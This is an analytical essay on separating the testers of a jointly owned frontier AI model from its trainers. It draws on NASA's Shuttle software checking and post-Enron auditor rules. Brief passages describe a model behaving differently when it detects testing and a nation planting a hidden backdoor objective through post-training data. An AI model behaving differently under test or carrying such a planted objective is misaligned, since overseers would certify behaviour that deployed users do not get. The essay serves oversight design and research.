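# Who should test a jointly trained AI model: separating evaluators from trainers in a multinational lab

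## What a joint AI lab is and why it matters who tests the model

A joint AI lab would be an organisation, owned and overseen by several states, that trains one frontier AI model for all of them to use. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Researchers have proposed such labs since at least 2023, largely in the hope of slowing the race between countries and keeping any one of them from controlling the most powerful systems. None exists as of December 2026. The closest is the planned European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture with more than €1 billion in initial funding. It should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

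Suppose states A, B and C jointly own an AI lab. Engineers from A have spent eight months training a model in a data centre in A. B and C helped to pay for it and intend to use it in their tax offices, hospitals and cyber-defence units, but none of their people took part in the training. Before the three governments use the model, somebody has to certify what it can do and how it behaves. If A's engineers sign the certificate, B and C are relying on them to judge their own work. B and C could insist on cross-national evaluation, meaning tests by staff from member states other than those whose staff trained the model, but those testers would start out knowing much less about the model than the engineers they are checking.

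Governments have begun to ask private companies for something similar. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

### Training and testing a frontier model

Training happens in stages. The training team, meaning the staff who choose the data, run the training and adjust the model's behaviour, first gathers an enormous amount of text, code and images and filters out material it does not want the model to learn from. In pre-training, thousands of chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until it predicts the gathered data well. The team saves copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints.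 The pre-trained model has absorbed a great deal but follows instructions poorly, so in post-training the team trains it on examples of good answers, rewards it for solving problems and teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. Finally, the team adds safeguards, such as filter programs that block harmful questions and answers.

Gains in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international team of researchers. A partner government that monitored only pre-training would miss this later stage, when the training team decides how the model will treat its users.

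Evaluating a model means testing it to measure what it can do and how it tends to behave. A tester might give it two hundred problems in virology or software exploitation and count the correct answers. In red-teaming, a kind of evaluation, testers act as adversaries and search for inputs that make the model fail. Results from either method depend heavily on the tester's effort. A model that fails a hacking task when simply asked to do it may succeed once the tester supplies tools, better instructions and more attempts. Results also depend on which version of the model is tested. To estimate the worst case, testers often want a "helpful-only" model, one that has not been trained to refuse requests.

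### How a result can go wrong

Some wrong results are plain mistakes. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish false negatives, where testers miss a dangerous capability, from false positives, where they credit the model with more than it can do. Short deadlines make both more likely. With three weeks or less, testers usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. The training team may also keep changing the model during testing, so the certificate describes a version nobody deploys. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over.

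Testers can also feel pressure to pass the model. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers a project in which the US government builds advanced AI alone. She argues that if tests are inconclusive, those running the project may accept some risk of catastrophe because they fear that an adversary will overtake them, and that an organisation without strong safeguards will tend to favour staff who give less cautious assessments. A joint lab would face the same pressure, and national prestige would add to it. Bringing in testers from B and C would only partly help, because B and C have also paid for the model and may want it just as much.

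A third danger is that someone deliberately trains a hidden objective into the model. A hidden objective is a goal that ordinary use does not reveal, and it can also arise by accident. A's engineers could slip examples into the post-training data that lead the model to write slightly weaker security code whenever a request comes from a ministry in B. A tester who only sends questions and reads answers would find this only by happening to send a request that triggers it. Charnock and colleagues cite earlier work in which such testing was unreliable at finding backdoors of this kind.

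Methods that catch mistakes may do little against a plant like that. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) borrow the accountants' distinction between error and fraud and rank audits of AI companies on four levels of assurance. They expect the two lower levels to catch errors and sloppy practice but generally not intentional deception. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies, but auditors at that level still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, and B and C would want to test that assumption.

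Finally, a state may misreport what the model can do. A might understate the model's skill at finding software flaws to keep that use for its own agencies, or overstate it to gain leverage in a negotiation. It could do this without reporting any false numbers. Charnock and colleagues mention developers who publish only results obtained with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. Testers from B and C have temptations too. B could exaggerate a danger to delay a release that favours A's industry, or find a flaw and secretly pass it to its own intelligence service. Cross-national evaluation helps guard against misreporting by A because it brings in people with different interests, but it doesn't protect against misreporting by B.

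### Independence, and the question of nationality

Software engineers developed much of the vocabulary for this decades ago. They use the term independent verification and validation (IV&V) for the checking of a system by an organisation separate from its developer. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter by a US committee that studied Space Shuttle software in the early 1990s, calls independence the most misunderstood feature of IV&V and divides it into three parts.

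Technical independence means that the checkers did not help build the system and form their view of the problem without influence from the builders. They should also use their own test tools. Where that is impractical, they should test the shared tools, in case a fault in one hides a fault in the system.

Managerial independence means that the checkers work for a different organisation from the one that builds the system. They decide which parts to examine, which methods and schedule to follow, and which problems to pursue. The committee adds that, for the best effect, the checkers should report their findings to the builders and to higher management at the same time, so the builders have no chance to soften them first.

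Financial independence means that someone other than the builders controls the checkers' budget. Otherwise, a project short of money can take it from the checkers. NASA's *SWE-141* uses the same three headings and describes checking that NASA funds and manages separately from each project.

Nationality is not on the list, and the committee had little reason to include it, since everyone it studied worked for one country. In a joint lab it becomes a separate question. A testing office could have its own budget, tools and director but be staffed wholly by citizens of A on secondment from A's ministries. It would meet all three criteria and still share A's interest in the outcome. Alternatively, four testers from B might run A's test suite on A's machines, report to a lab manager from A and be paid from that manager's budget. They would be foreign but hardly independent in any other respect.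 The testers' nationality probably matters less than their employer, meaning the government that can promote them, recall them or pressure them when a finding is unwelcome.

Recent work on AI testing comes close to this point but doesn't quite make it a fourth heading. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence. They call their highest level of assurance "treaty-grade" and connect it with possible cooperation between the US and China. It requires several separately chosen audit teams with no shared dependencies, and they write that it may need representation from more than one jurisdiction. In January 2026 they judged that level infeasible for now.

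Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) consider the question from the weaker partner's side in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* They define evaluators as independent when they can exercise their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. Evaluators also need the practical ability to run and repeat the tests, and enough continuity to keep testing over time. Taking part in an evaluation does not guarantee any of this. Under an agreement that promises C only a place among the testers, C's staff could write half the test questions and put their names on the report while A runs the model, scores the answers and decides what to publish.

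### How much the testers can see

Independence determines whose interests the testers serve, but how much they can find out depends on their access. Charnock and colleagues divide this into access to the model, information about the model, and time. They sort access to the model into three levels.

| Level | What the tester can do | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs; in generous versions, also read the model's written reasoning, query earlier checkpoints and switch off filters | Finding dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards, with results that hang on the tester's skill at prompting |
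| Grey-box | See the probabilities the model gives each possible next word and some of its internal signals; train it further on the tester's own data | Tighter estimates from fewer samples, and drawing out behaviour that prompting does not reach |
| White-box | Read and alter the internal activity in full; train the model towards any goal the tester sets | Examining how the model represents honesty or lying, and provoking hidden behaviour by direct intervention |

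These labels are not standard, so a treaty that promised only "grey-box access" would invite disputes over what the term covers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, uses "grey-box" to mean access to the records of a model in use (its logs, instructions and tool calls) but not to its internals. Its "white-box" category includes the training data and the whole production pipeline, which Charnock and colleagues count separately, as information.

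For a joint lab, that information may matter as much as the weights. A tester who can search the post-training data for every example that mentions state B can look for a planted objective more directly than one who can only question the finished model. Brundage and colleagues extend the list to training logs, incident reports, meeting notes, staff interviews, and accounts of how the lab used its computing power, which auditors can use to look for undeclared training runs. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is an appropriate length of time for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had about a week.

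Under access parity, outside testers may see and use whatever the developer's own staff may for the same work. This standard is simpler than any list of access rights. One way to approach it is to use an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the developer's organisation with access close to an employee's.

Developers have real reasons to limit testers' access. A tester with grey-box access can work out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it returns, and one with a helpful-only model could use it to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly manage these risks, for instance by letting testers work on site or through an interface that never releases the weights. The trade-secret argument is weaker in a joint lab because B and C also own the model, but the security argument is as strong as before. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls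 can also restrict what foreign nationals may see, so A could sign a treaty promising B's testers full access and then find that its own laws forbid it.

Independence and access often conflict, because the people with the least stake in passing the model are often those who know it least. A's engineers know which data went in, which runs failed and where the model is likely to break, but their careers depend on the result. Testers from C have less to lose by failing the model, but they will have learned most of what they know about it from A's engineers. The National Academies committee found the same problem in ordinary software. The US Air Force told the committee that findings took longer to reach the developers when the checkers were farther from the daily work. Checkers inside the developer's own company learned the system faster and cost less, but they faced pressure from their peers,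 and those who worked right beside the developers risked approving the group's bad decisions without noticing. On the Trident submarine programme, the Navy had one of its laboratories write the software and a second, independent one check it, which kept money, management and technical work separate, although both laboratories still answered to the Navy.

### What the proposals say about testing

The published plans for joint labs contain much more detail on voting, membership and physical security than on who runs the tests.

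Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that matches people across nearly all mental work.) They think audits that begin once a system exists come too late, since it might improve rapidly during training, so they want constant oversight with the means to abort a run. Somebody would have to verify that MAGIC's early scientific products were safe before release, but they do not say who. Their criteria for choosing research staff include conflicts of interest and, as far as possible, international representation, but they apply to all research staff and do not separate testers from builders. They mention outside auditing only as a possible complement to the consortium. A companion policy paper, *Taking control* (2023),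 suggests that MAGIC itself "could develop evaluations", which would have the same organization build and test the models. MAGIC's scientists would also work in compartments, which is a sensible precaution against spies but would seriously hinder a tester who needs to see all of the work.

The most concrete plan is "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. The research group Forethought offers the plan as work in progress, and its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty in plain English. The founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and the project would hire one or more companies to build the system. The treaty's preamble defines a safe model as one that has been "extensively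 tested and evaluated" to minimise the risk of losing control of it, but the draft does not assign that testing to anyone.

By default, a simple majority would choose the testers, and the US holds 52 per cent of the votes. The draft lists the major decisions that need two thirds, including which company to hire, what constraints to place on the AI's values and when to deploy a model, but the choice of testers is not on the list. The draft also requires a "responsible scaling policy", a set of safety rules that development must follow, and this does need two thirds. The other members could refuse to approve the policy until it named testers they trusted.

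Their control over deployment is less secure than it looks. The other founding members share 15 per cent of the equity, and countries in good standing have 10 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent is for sale to newcomers, including companies, but companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought all of it and only voting shares counted, the US's 52 per cent of the equity would give it 67.5 per cent of the votes (52 out of 77), enough to approve a release alone. The main text of the proposal prevents this by also requiring the consent of two thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

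The gap in testing is odd, because the plan otherwise includes safeguards against the US, its leading member, taking the project over. Every founding member's leadership would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and the members would hold the encrypted weights in separate pieces. The treaty also says that the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person, which amounts to a ban on one kind of hidden objective, but it provides no means of checking. Member states that train large models of their own must accept oversight from the project, but no corresponding body inspects the project's model. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) aims to give other countries influence over a small number of decisions and let the US "call the shots day to day". This aim may partly explain the gap, since testing looks like a day-to-day matter until someone disputes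 a result.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, separates testing from training when private companies build the models. Independent bodies such as government AI safety institutes would run their own tests, perhaps with access to the weights, and regulators could hold back a release until the results satisfied them. Belfield also sketches a joint project between the US and its allies, and the allies' institutes would be natural candidates to test its models.

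Hastings-Woodhouse proposes the most detailed scheme, though she wrote it for a project under one government. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever computing power grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance. They would have to present a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that going ahead is safe) before and after pre-training, before any internal use, and before each new permission. A board of technical experts would then vote, and the project could proceed only with a supermajority. The board would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors, which is close to access parity.

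Two further bodies would be separate from the technical teams. An internal audit team would look for weaknesses in the project's safety methods, and a risk-monitoring team would only estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that having a separate team for risk monitoring is open to dispute. A 1983 report by the US National Research Council recommended a clear distinction between assessing a risk and managing it, but did not recommend assigning the two tasks to different staff, because they might stop talking to each other. She thinks the stakes justify separate staff anyway, and proposes weekly meetings so that they keep sharing information.

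A joint lab could copy most of this. It would still have to decide who runs the tests behind the safety case, since in her scheme the technical teams assemble the evidence and the others examine it. It would also have to consider nationality. Her project doesn't need to, because favouring the US is not a defect in a model the US builds for itself.

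## NASA's independent checking of flight software

NASA tried two ways of checking the Space Shuttle's flight software. In the Shuttle's first years, the companies that wrote the software also did most of the checking. In 1988 NASA began paying a separate company to check it again, and within three years the Shuttle's managers wanted to cancel the contract. The resulting dispute produced detailed evidence of what the outside checkers found, what they missed and who decided what they could examine.

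### How the Shuttle got outside checkers

Computers controlled almost every phase of a Shuttle flight, because launch and re-entry needed reactions too fast and precise for a pilot. IBM wrote the primary software, which ran on four computers at once, and Rockwell wrote a smaller backup that ran on a fifth. Each mission needed changes to thousands of lines of code.

After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, a presidential commission asked for an outside audit of how NASA assessed risk. The auditors examined software too, although it had not caused the accident. In January 1988 they reported that IBM was carrying out the "independent" checks on software it had produced, with some further checks by NASA's Johnson Space Center. A House of Representatives committee repeated the complaint in March. In May NASA expanded an existing contract with Intermetrics to include independent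 verification and validation (IV&V).

The Shuttle Program Office, which paid for the contract, soon planned to end it. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, looked into the dispute. GAO (1991) found that the programme had carried out only 6 of Intermetrics's 219 recommendations. It had dismissed some of the others, postponed some to later versions of the software and not yet reviewed the rest. Programme officials said the problems Intermetrics found were insignificant or NASA's own checks would have caught them, and that they could spend the $4 million a year better elsewhere. GAO disagreed, partly because NASA's own guidance called for checks by someone with no stake in the software.

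NASA then asked for one more opinion, from the committee whose three kinds of independence the previous section described. By this time IV&V cost $3.2 million a year, about 3 per cent of the roughly $100 million that NASA spent on developing and checking the flight software. The committee concluded in July 1992 that the process was "not adequate without IV&V", and NASA kept IV&V. The full report is the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993).

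NASA kept a smaller checking team than it had started with. According to the National Research Council, Intermetrics had begun with 40 full-time staff covering fifteen functions and now had 24 covering six. The team still examined the software for ascent, orbit and re-entry, but no longer examined, for instance, the tools engineers used to build it.

### The Endeavour error

One episode shows how the programme office's control of the budget affected what the checkers found. It began with a report of an arithmetic error in the flight software involving numerical precision. A computer can store a number in single precision or, using more memory, in double precision, which keeps more digits. Copying a number from double to single precision can cut digits off. The Shuttle Avionics Software Control Board, the NASA body that approved changes to the code, told the developers and Intermetrics to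 look for similar errors.

Intermetrics built a tool to search for every place where the software mixed the two, and it found more than 3,400 in the primary software. Its staff sorted these by whether the value would lose its most significant digits, its least significant digits or nothing. Then money and time ran short. Intermetrics never ran the same search on the backup software, and the programme office limited the detailed work on the primary software to functions it classed as safety-critical. It did not class the Lambert targeting routine, which calculates the engine firings needed to meet another object in orbit, as safety-critical.

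In May 1992, on Endeavour's first flight, the crew tried to reach an Intelsat satellite they had come to repair. The Lambert routine stored the Shuttle's position and velocity in double precision but the limits on its calculation in single precision, and this mismatch kept it from settling on an answer. NASA nearly called off the rescue before working around the problem by sending up a suitable value from the ground.

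IBM's code correctly followed NASA's written requirements, which specified the precision of those variables, and the software had passed all its preflight tests. In their inspections, the developers checked the code against the requirements but generally did not check whether the requirements were right. The National Research Council committee thought that Intermetrics "may well have discovered the Lambert error" if the programme office had let it continue, or would at least have recommended resolving every mismatch.

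That is a judgement about something that never happened. The case is also complicated because Intermetrics told the committee that it had done the precision search in a separate systems-engineering role, not as the IV&V contractor. But in both roles it depended on the same programme office, which saved some money by dropping an inquiry into a kind of error it already knew about.

### What kind of independence the Shuttle had

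The National Research Council's committee judged that the Shuttle's independent verification and validation contractors had good technical independence but little managerial or financial independence. One of them, Intermetrics, reported to the Shuttle Program Office, at the same level as the developers. If its staff found a problem they thought serious and the office disagreed, they had no higher authority to turn to.

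| Form | Who does the checking | Who directs the checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate contractor, or a separate team from the customer's own staff | A part of the customer's organisation that is not directly involved in development |
| Modified | A separate company | The same office that directs and funds the developers |
| Internal | The developer's own staff | A different level of management from the one in charge of development |
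| Embedded | The developer's own staff, working beside the builders | The same management as the builders |

"Embedded" here refers to the developer's employees, unlike the embedded evaluators of the previous section, who are outsiders. The Shuttle program used both the modified form, with Intermetrics as the checker, and the internal form, with separate checking teams at the companies that wrote the software.

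Even the technical independence was incomplete, because Intermetrics supplied the compiler, the program that turns engineers' code into instructions the computer can run. For that part of the system, it was checking its own product. Still, five of its error reports led to changes in the compiler and documentation, after it found that programmers were using parts of memory addresses that were reserved for the processor. A joint lab could easily end up in a similar position, since the people best able to test a model may already have written some of the tools used to train it.

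### What the checkers found

The committee counted 37 error reports that the IV&V contractors had written or prompted since 1988. Twelve described severity 1 faults, which could destroy the Shuttle or kill its crew, however unlikely that was. Four of the twelve concerned the boundary between IBM's software and Rockwell's. One of these faults could have shut down all the main engines. The other three could have led to the loss of the Shuttle and its crew if the backup software had been needed during an aborted ascent. Each developer inspected its own work closely but largely trusted the other's description of the boundary.

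The developers' own checks were strong, and the committee never suggested that IV&V could replace them. According to IBM's figures, its internal checks caught about 80 per cent of errors before it assembled each new version of the software and 98 per cent before release. Eight severity 1 errors remained in code that flew between 1981 and the committee's review, but none took effect in flight. The 98 per cent figure may be too high, because IBM could count only the errors that were eventually found.

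The programme office could call this work insignificant partly because the two sides were counting different things. GAO's 219 were recommendations, which managers may refuse because they are trivial or because they don't want the expense. The committee's 37 were error reports, and NASA's own checks had not caught the serious errors when Intermetrics reported them. None of these figures comes from a comparison of similar projects with and without IV&V, so they cannot show how many of the errors IBM or Rockwell would have found later.

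Later evidence is weaker. NASA cites an internal review of four projects at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, whose staff perceived benefits from IV&V beyond those of their own checks. This suggests that the people being checked did not consider IV&V a waste, but it measures opinion. I would put more weight on the Shuttle's severity 1 reports, which describe specific faults that engineers could confirm.

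Such findings depended on long experience. IBM told the committee that a new employee needed at least two years to understand the flight software adequately, and the 24 people at Intermetrics had worked on Shuttle systems for nearly seven years on average. Testers whom a partner state sends to a joint lab a few weeks before release would lack comparable experience with the model.

### How NASA's IV&V works today

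NASA now requires independent verification and validation (IV&V) for human spaceflight, for any project that will cost more than $1 billion over its life, and for projects with significant radioactive material. Smaller projects need it if they meet set criteria for cost or priority and their payload falls into one of the two most demanding risk classes. The head of the directorate responsible for a mission can add others. The rule follows a 2012 recommendation by NASA's safety advisory panel, which wanted a fixed threshold and, wherever NASA could not pay for IV&V, a named person who would accept the risk in writing.

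Under NASA's *SWE-223*, a project that wants an exemption from independent verification and validation (IV&V) must justify its request in writing. An advisory board reviews the request, and the agency's chief of safety and mission assurance, not the project manager, makes the final decision. The Katherine Johnson IV&V Facility in West Virginia normally performs IV&V, with funding separate from the project's. This gives the facility much of the financial and managerial independence that Intermetrics lacked.

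The independent checking team reports to the project's managers, engineers and software assurance staff. NASA's *8.06*, a handbook page that reproduces the agency's standard for this work, says that developers must not be able to withhold findings from programme management by insisting on approving them first. Technical independence requires that nobody on the team helped develop the system.

The team is not entirely free to choose what it examines, because it must negotiate its plan with the project it is checking and then get a safety official's agreement. Some negotiation is unavoidable, since the team needs the project's documents and has to fit the project's schedule, but it also gives the project a chance to argue for a narrower scope.

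Under NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), the facility's technical procedure, the team examines the original mission concept, the requirements, the design, the source code, and the test plans and results. The plan sets out the team's access to the project's document stores and issue trackers, and how it will obtain proprietary or classified material. Settling this in advance is sensible, because access was a reported problem on the Shuttle. Several people told the 1993 committee that disputes over proprietary information kept NASA and Intermetrics from routinely getting enough documentation of the developers' methods, though the committee could not establish whether the developers were withholding it.

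The team is far smaller than the group that writes the software, so it cannot examine everything. It rates the parts of the system by the likelihood and impact of a fault, concentrates on the highest-rated parts, and revises the ratings as the project changes. For each part, the team asks whether the software will do what it should, avoid doing what it shouldn't, and respond properly when something goes wrong. The procedure links these questions to IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification and validation, which calls for analysis across all normal and abnormal operating conditions.

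The second question is the hardest to apply to AI. NASA's checkers can trace each requirement through the design to specific source code, then ask why any remaining code is there. No engineer writes a model's weights, so a tester cannot search them for a function that nobody requested. Testers in a joint lab could still start early by examining the training data and post-training plans before the run, as NASA's team examines requirements before anyone writes the code.

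### When a project rejects a finding

When the team finds a problem, it writes it up and rates its severity. Colleagues review issues in the two highest severity classes before the team sends them to the project, which should reduce false alarms. The team then tracks each issue until either the team or the project closes it. Under NASA's standard, the team must ensure that the project addresses the defects the team finds, but *IVV 09-1* has no step for when a project manager refuses. The team can record the matter as a risk and advise at the project's formal reviews on whether to go ahead, but the procedure does not give it a veto.

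The Shuttle programme handled such disagreements through waivers, which were formal decisions to accept the risk of flying with a known fault. Intermetrics found seven severity 1 errors in abort scenarios, and the programme waived six of them. That may have been reasonable, because severity ratings did not reflect likelihood and some abort scenarios required several failures at once. A waiver at least leaves a record of the decision that later investigators can examine. The equivalent in a joint lab would be a signed statement, copied to every member state, that the lab's leadership knew of a finding and released the model anyway.

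### Where the arrangement weakens

Limited funding can still reduce the scope of IV&V. If NASA's central IV&V budget cannot cover a project that qualifies, the project must pay for the work itself or seek a waiver. Paying for it brings back some of the financial dependence that the central budget was meant to remove. The 1993 committee also noted that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to reduce IV&V when large software changes call for more of it.

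Some contracts also let the developer choose and hire its own IV&V company. NASA can then set up a surveillance team, which attends meetings, reads the company's plans and reports concerns to NASA. This team does not normally analyse the software. If it suspects a systemic problem with the company's analysis, it may do so, but it has to negotiate access with the developer first. A partner state in a joint lab would be in much the same position if it only had the right to observe tests run by a company that the training team had hired.

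The checkers also make mistakes. The facility revised its procedure in 2021 after its staff overlooked some software requirements within their scope. They had concentrated on requirements that the project planned to verify by testing, and missed others that it planned to verify by analysis, demonstration or inspection.

### Checkers and builders under one government

NASA's checkers and builders answer to one government. When the Shuttle managers tried to end IV&V, a House committee and GAO could both press NASA to keep it, and NASA had strong reasons to listen because they oversaw the agency and its budget. Today, one official can decide a project's waiver request for the whole agency. A joint lab would have to create that authority by treaty. If the lab's safety chief came from country A, testers from country B might reasonably doubt a ruling that they had seen enough of A's work. B's parliament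 could not order A's engineers to show them more.

NASA's procedures also rely on the developers wanting the system to work. The security checks in *IVV 09-1* mainly cover attackers getting into a mission's systems, and the team learns about the software largely from material the developers supply. Relying on the developers in this way was reasonable for the Shuttle, since neither IBM nor Rockwell stood to gain from a hidden fault, but in a joint lab the state whose engineers supplied the material might.

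## Financial auditors after Enron and environmental auditors in Gujarat

NASA's outside checkers worked for the same government as the engineers whose software they examined. Company auditors work for separate firms, but the company under audit usually chooses and pays them. The collapse of Enron, a Texas energy trader, in 2001 led US lawmakers to rewrite the rules for auditors but keep that basic arrangement. Later in the decade, economists working with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat changed it in a randomised trial, in which about half of the factories no longer chose or paid their own auditors.

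### Arthur Andersen at Enron

Enron was the seventh largest listed company in the US when it declared bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. It had kept billions of dollars of business off its books, some of it through investment funds run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest US accounting firms, was Enron's outside auditor, responsible for examining the accounts and telling investors whether they gave a fair picture.

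Andersen also did Enron's internal audits, the checks a company makes for its own managers, and sold it advice. In 2000 Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for consulting, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). Andersen billed $5.7 million for advice on Fastow's funds and one other off-the-books venture, so its auditors had to judge deals that their colleagues had helped design.

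Staff also moved between the two firms, which left Andersen's auditors checking the books of a former colleague. Richard Causey worked on the Enron account as a senior manager at Andersen's Houston office, then joined Enron and became its chief accounting officer, CFO magazine reported.

Enron's directors thought the company's closeness to Andersen, its auditor, was an advantage. Robert Jaedicke, a former accounting professor who had chaired the board's audit committee for more than ten years, maintained that Enron gained a lot from Andersen's daily involvement and its help in planning the most complex transactions from the start. One director, Lord Wakeham, had worried that Andersen might be too close to the managers, but most of the others had not.

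Andersen knew the client well. Its staff had many misgivings about Enron's accounting and discussed them inside the firm, but Andersen accepted the accounting anyway. Enron's directors said they had regularly given Andersen the chance to speak without managers in the room, and that it had never raised these concerns with them. In March 2001 Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his role overseeing the Enron work because Enron asked it to. At a Senate hearing, Senator Susan Collins asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management. He said no, and added that they "would not last very long if they did that".

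It is harder to establish how far the fees explain Andersen's silence. Its chief executive, Joseph Berardino, said on television that Enron accounted for a fraction of 1 per cent of the fees of a $10 billion organisation, as CFO reported. The Senate's figures support him, since $52 million is about half of 1 per cent. But a partner whose main client is Enron has far more to lose than the firm does. In February 2001 Andersen staff met to discuss the account, and the firm kept Enron as a client. According to Fox News (2015), the staff estimated that the fees could reach $100 million a year and judged that the firm could manage the risks. They evidently considered the money, though the documents do not show that it decided the matter.

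Andersen gave up its US auditing licences in 2002, after a jury convicted it on criminal charges connected with Enron. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but by then other firms had bought most of Andersen's practices, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*.

### What each of the new rules prevents

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, which the Congressional Research Service (2003) described as perhaps the most far-reaching change to US securities law since the 1930s. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, then tightened its rules in *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* (2003). Most of the detail is in Rule 2-01.

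Under the rule's general test, an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor could not be impartial. The SEC looks first at whether the auditor and client have shared or conflicting interests, and whether the auditor is checking its own work, acting as the client's manager or employee, or arguing the client's case (SEC, 2021). The rule then sets out specific prohibitions, several of which correspond closely to what went wrong at Enron.

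An auditor may not keep the client's books, design its financial information systems, value its assets or take over its internal audit, unless the results will clearly not be part of the audit. This prevents firms from checking their own work. An auditor also may not provide other services, including management, executive recruitment, investment banking and legal work, because they would make it part of the client's team or its advocate.

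The restrictions on pay deal with a different danger. An auditor may not accept a fee that depends on the result, and an audit partner may not earn a bonus for selling the client other services. The second restriction partly answers Berardino's argument, because a partner's income may depend on one client even when the firm's does not.

The lead partner on an audit, and the partner who reviews the lead's work, must leave after five years and stay away for five. Other senior partners may serve seven years and must then stay away for two. The firm can stay indefinitely. According to SEC staff answers reproduced by PwC, partner rotation is partly meant to bring a "fresh look" to the accounts. It also limits how long a partner and a finance director have to become close.

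A cooling-off period covers moves like Causey's. If a member of the audit team takes a job overseeing the client's financial reporting, the firm loses its independence unless that person left the team at least one full audit cycle (roughly a year) earlier. Without this gap, an auditor hoping for a job at the client might go easy on it and, once hired, would know exactly which tests former colleagues were going to run. The rule also bars anyone who moves from the client to the audit firm from influencing the audit of any period in which they worked for the client.

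Finally, Sarbanes-Oxley took the hiring of auditors away from the managers who prepare the accounts. The company's audit committee, made up of independent directors, now appoints the auditor, sets its fee and oversees its work. Under Rule 2-01, the committee must also approve almost all the auditor's other services in advance. These rules make it harder for a finance director to have an audit partner removed for raising objections. They would not have been enough at Enron, where no member of Jaedicke's committee had ever telephoned Andersen directly, and the committee reviewed Andersen's independence every year and found no sign of a problem.

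Mondaq's *SEC Updates Auditor Independence Framework* says the SEC amended Rule 2-01 in 2020, mainly to relax or clarify its treatment of loans, related companies and business relationships. A larger change may follow. In September 2026, *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the SEC planned to ease audit rules introduced after Enron.

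### The regulator's own troubles

Sarbanes-Oxley also created a body to oversee auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It inspects audit firms, sets auditing standards and can punish firms that break them. Most of its money comes from a compulsory levy on listed companies and stockbrokers, set at $306 million for 2026. No company can withhold its share because it dislikes an inspection, so the PCAOB is financially independent of the industry, whereas auditors depend on their clients for fees.

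The PCAOB has much less independence from the government, because the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to fold it into the SEC. It survived because the Senate's procedural referee kept the plan out of a budget bill, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate's Nonpartisan Referee*. In January 2026 the SEC chose a new chair, a retired partner from the audit firm Ernst & Young, and three other new members. The 2026 budget is 9.4 per cent smaller than the previous year's and cuts the chair's pay by 52 per cent, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*.

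The new board has since proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to assess their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). It also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). The PCAOB was still operating in October 2026, when it revised its plans for new standards after its first public consultation on them (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*).

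Supporters think these changes cut unnecessary costs, and a smaller regulator may still do its job well. But a joint lab could have the same problem if its founders guaranteed the testing office funding from every member state, then left its budget and appointments to a council in which one state has most of the votes.

### Whether long-serving auditors do better work

Jaedicke was right that auditors need to know the business, though his defence of the "integrated audit" sounds bad in hindsight. A new auditor has to learn how the client makes money, where its records are and which of its estimates are doubtful. In Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011), Richard Hatfield, an accounting professor at the University of Alabama, estimated that this takes two to three years. IBM gave a similar figure for learning the Shuttle's flight software.

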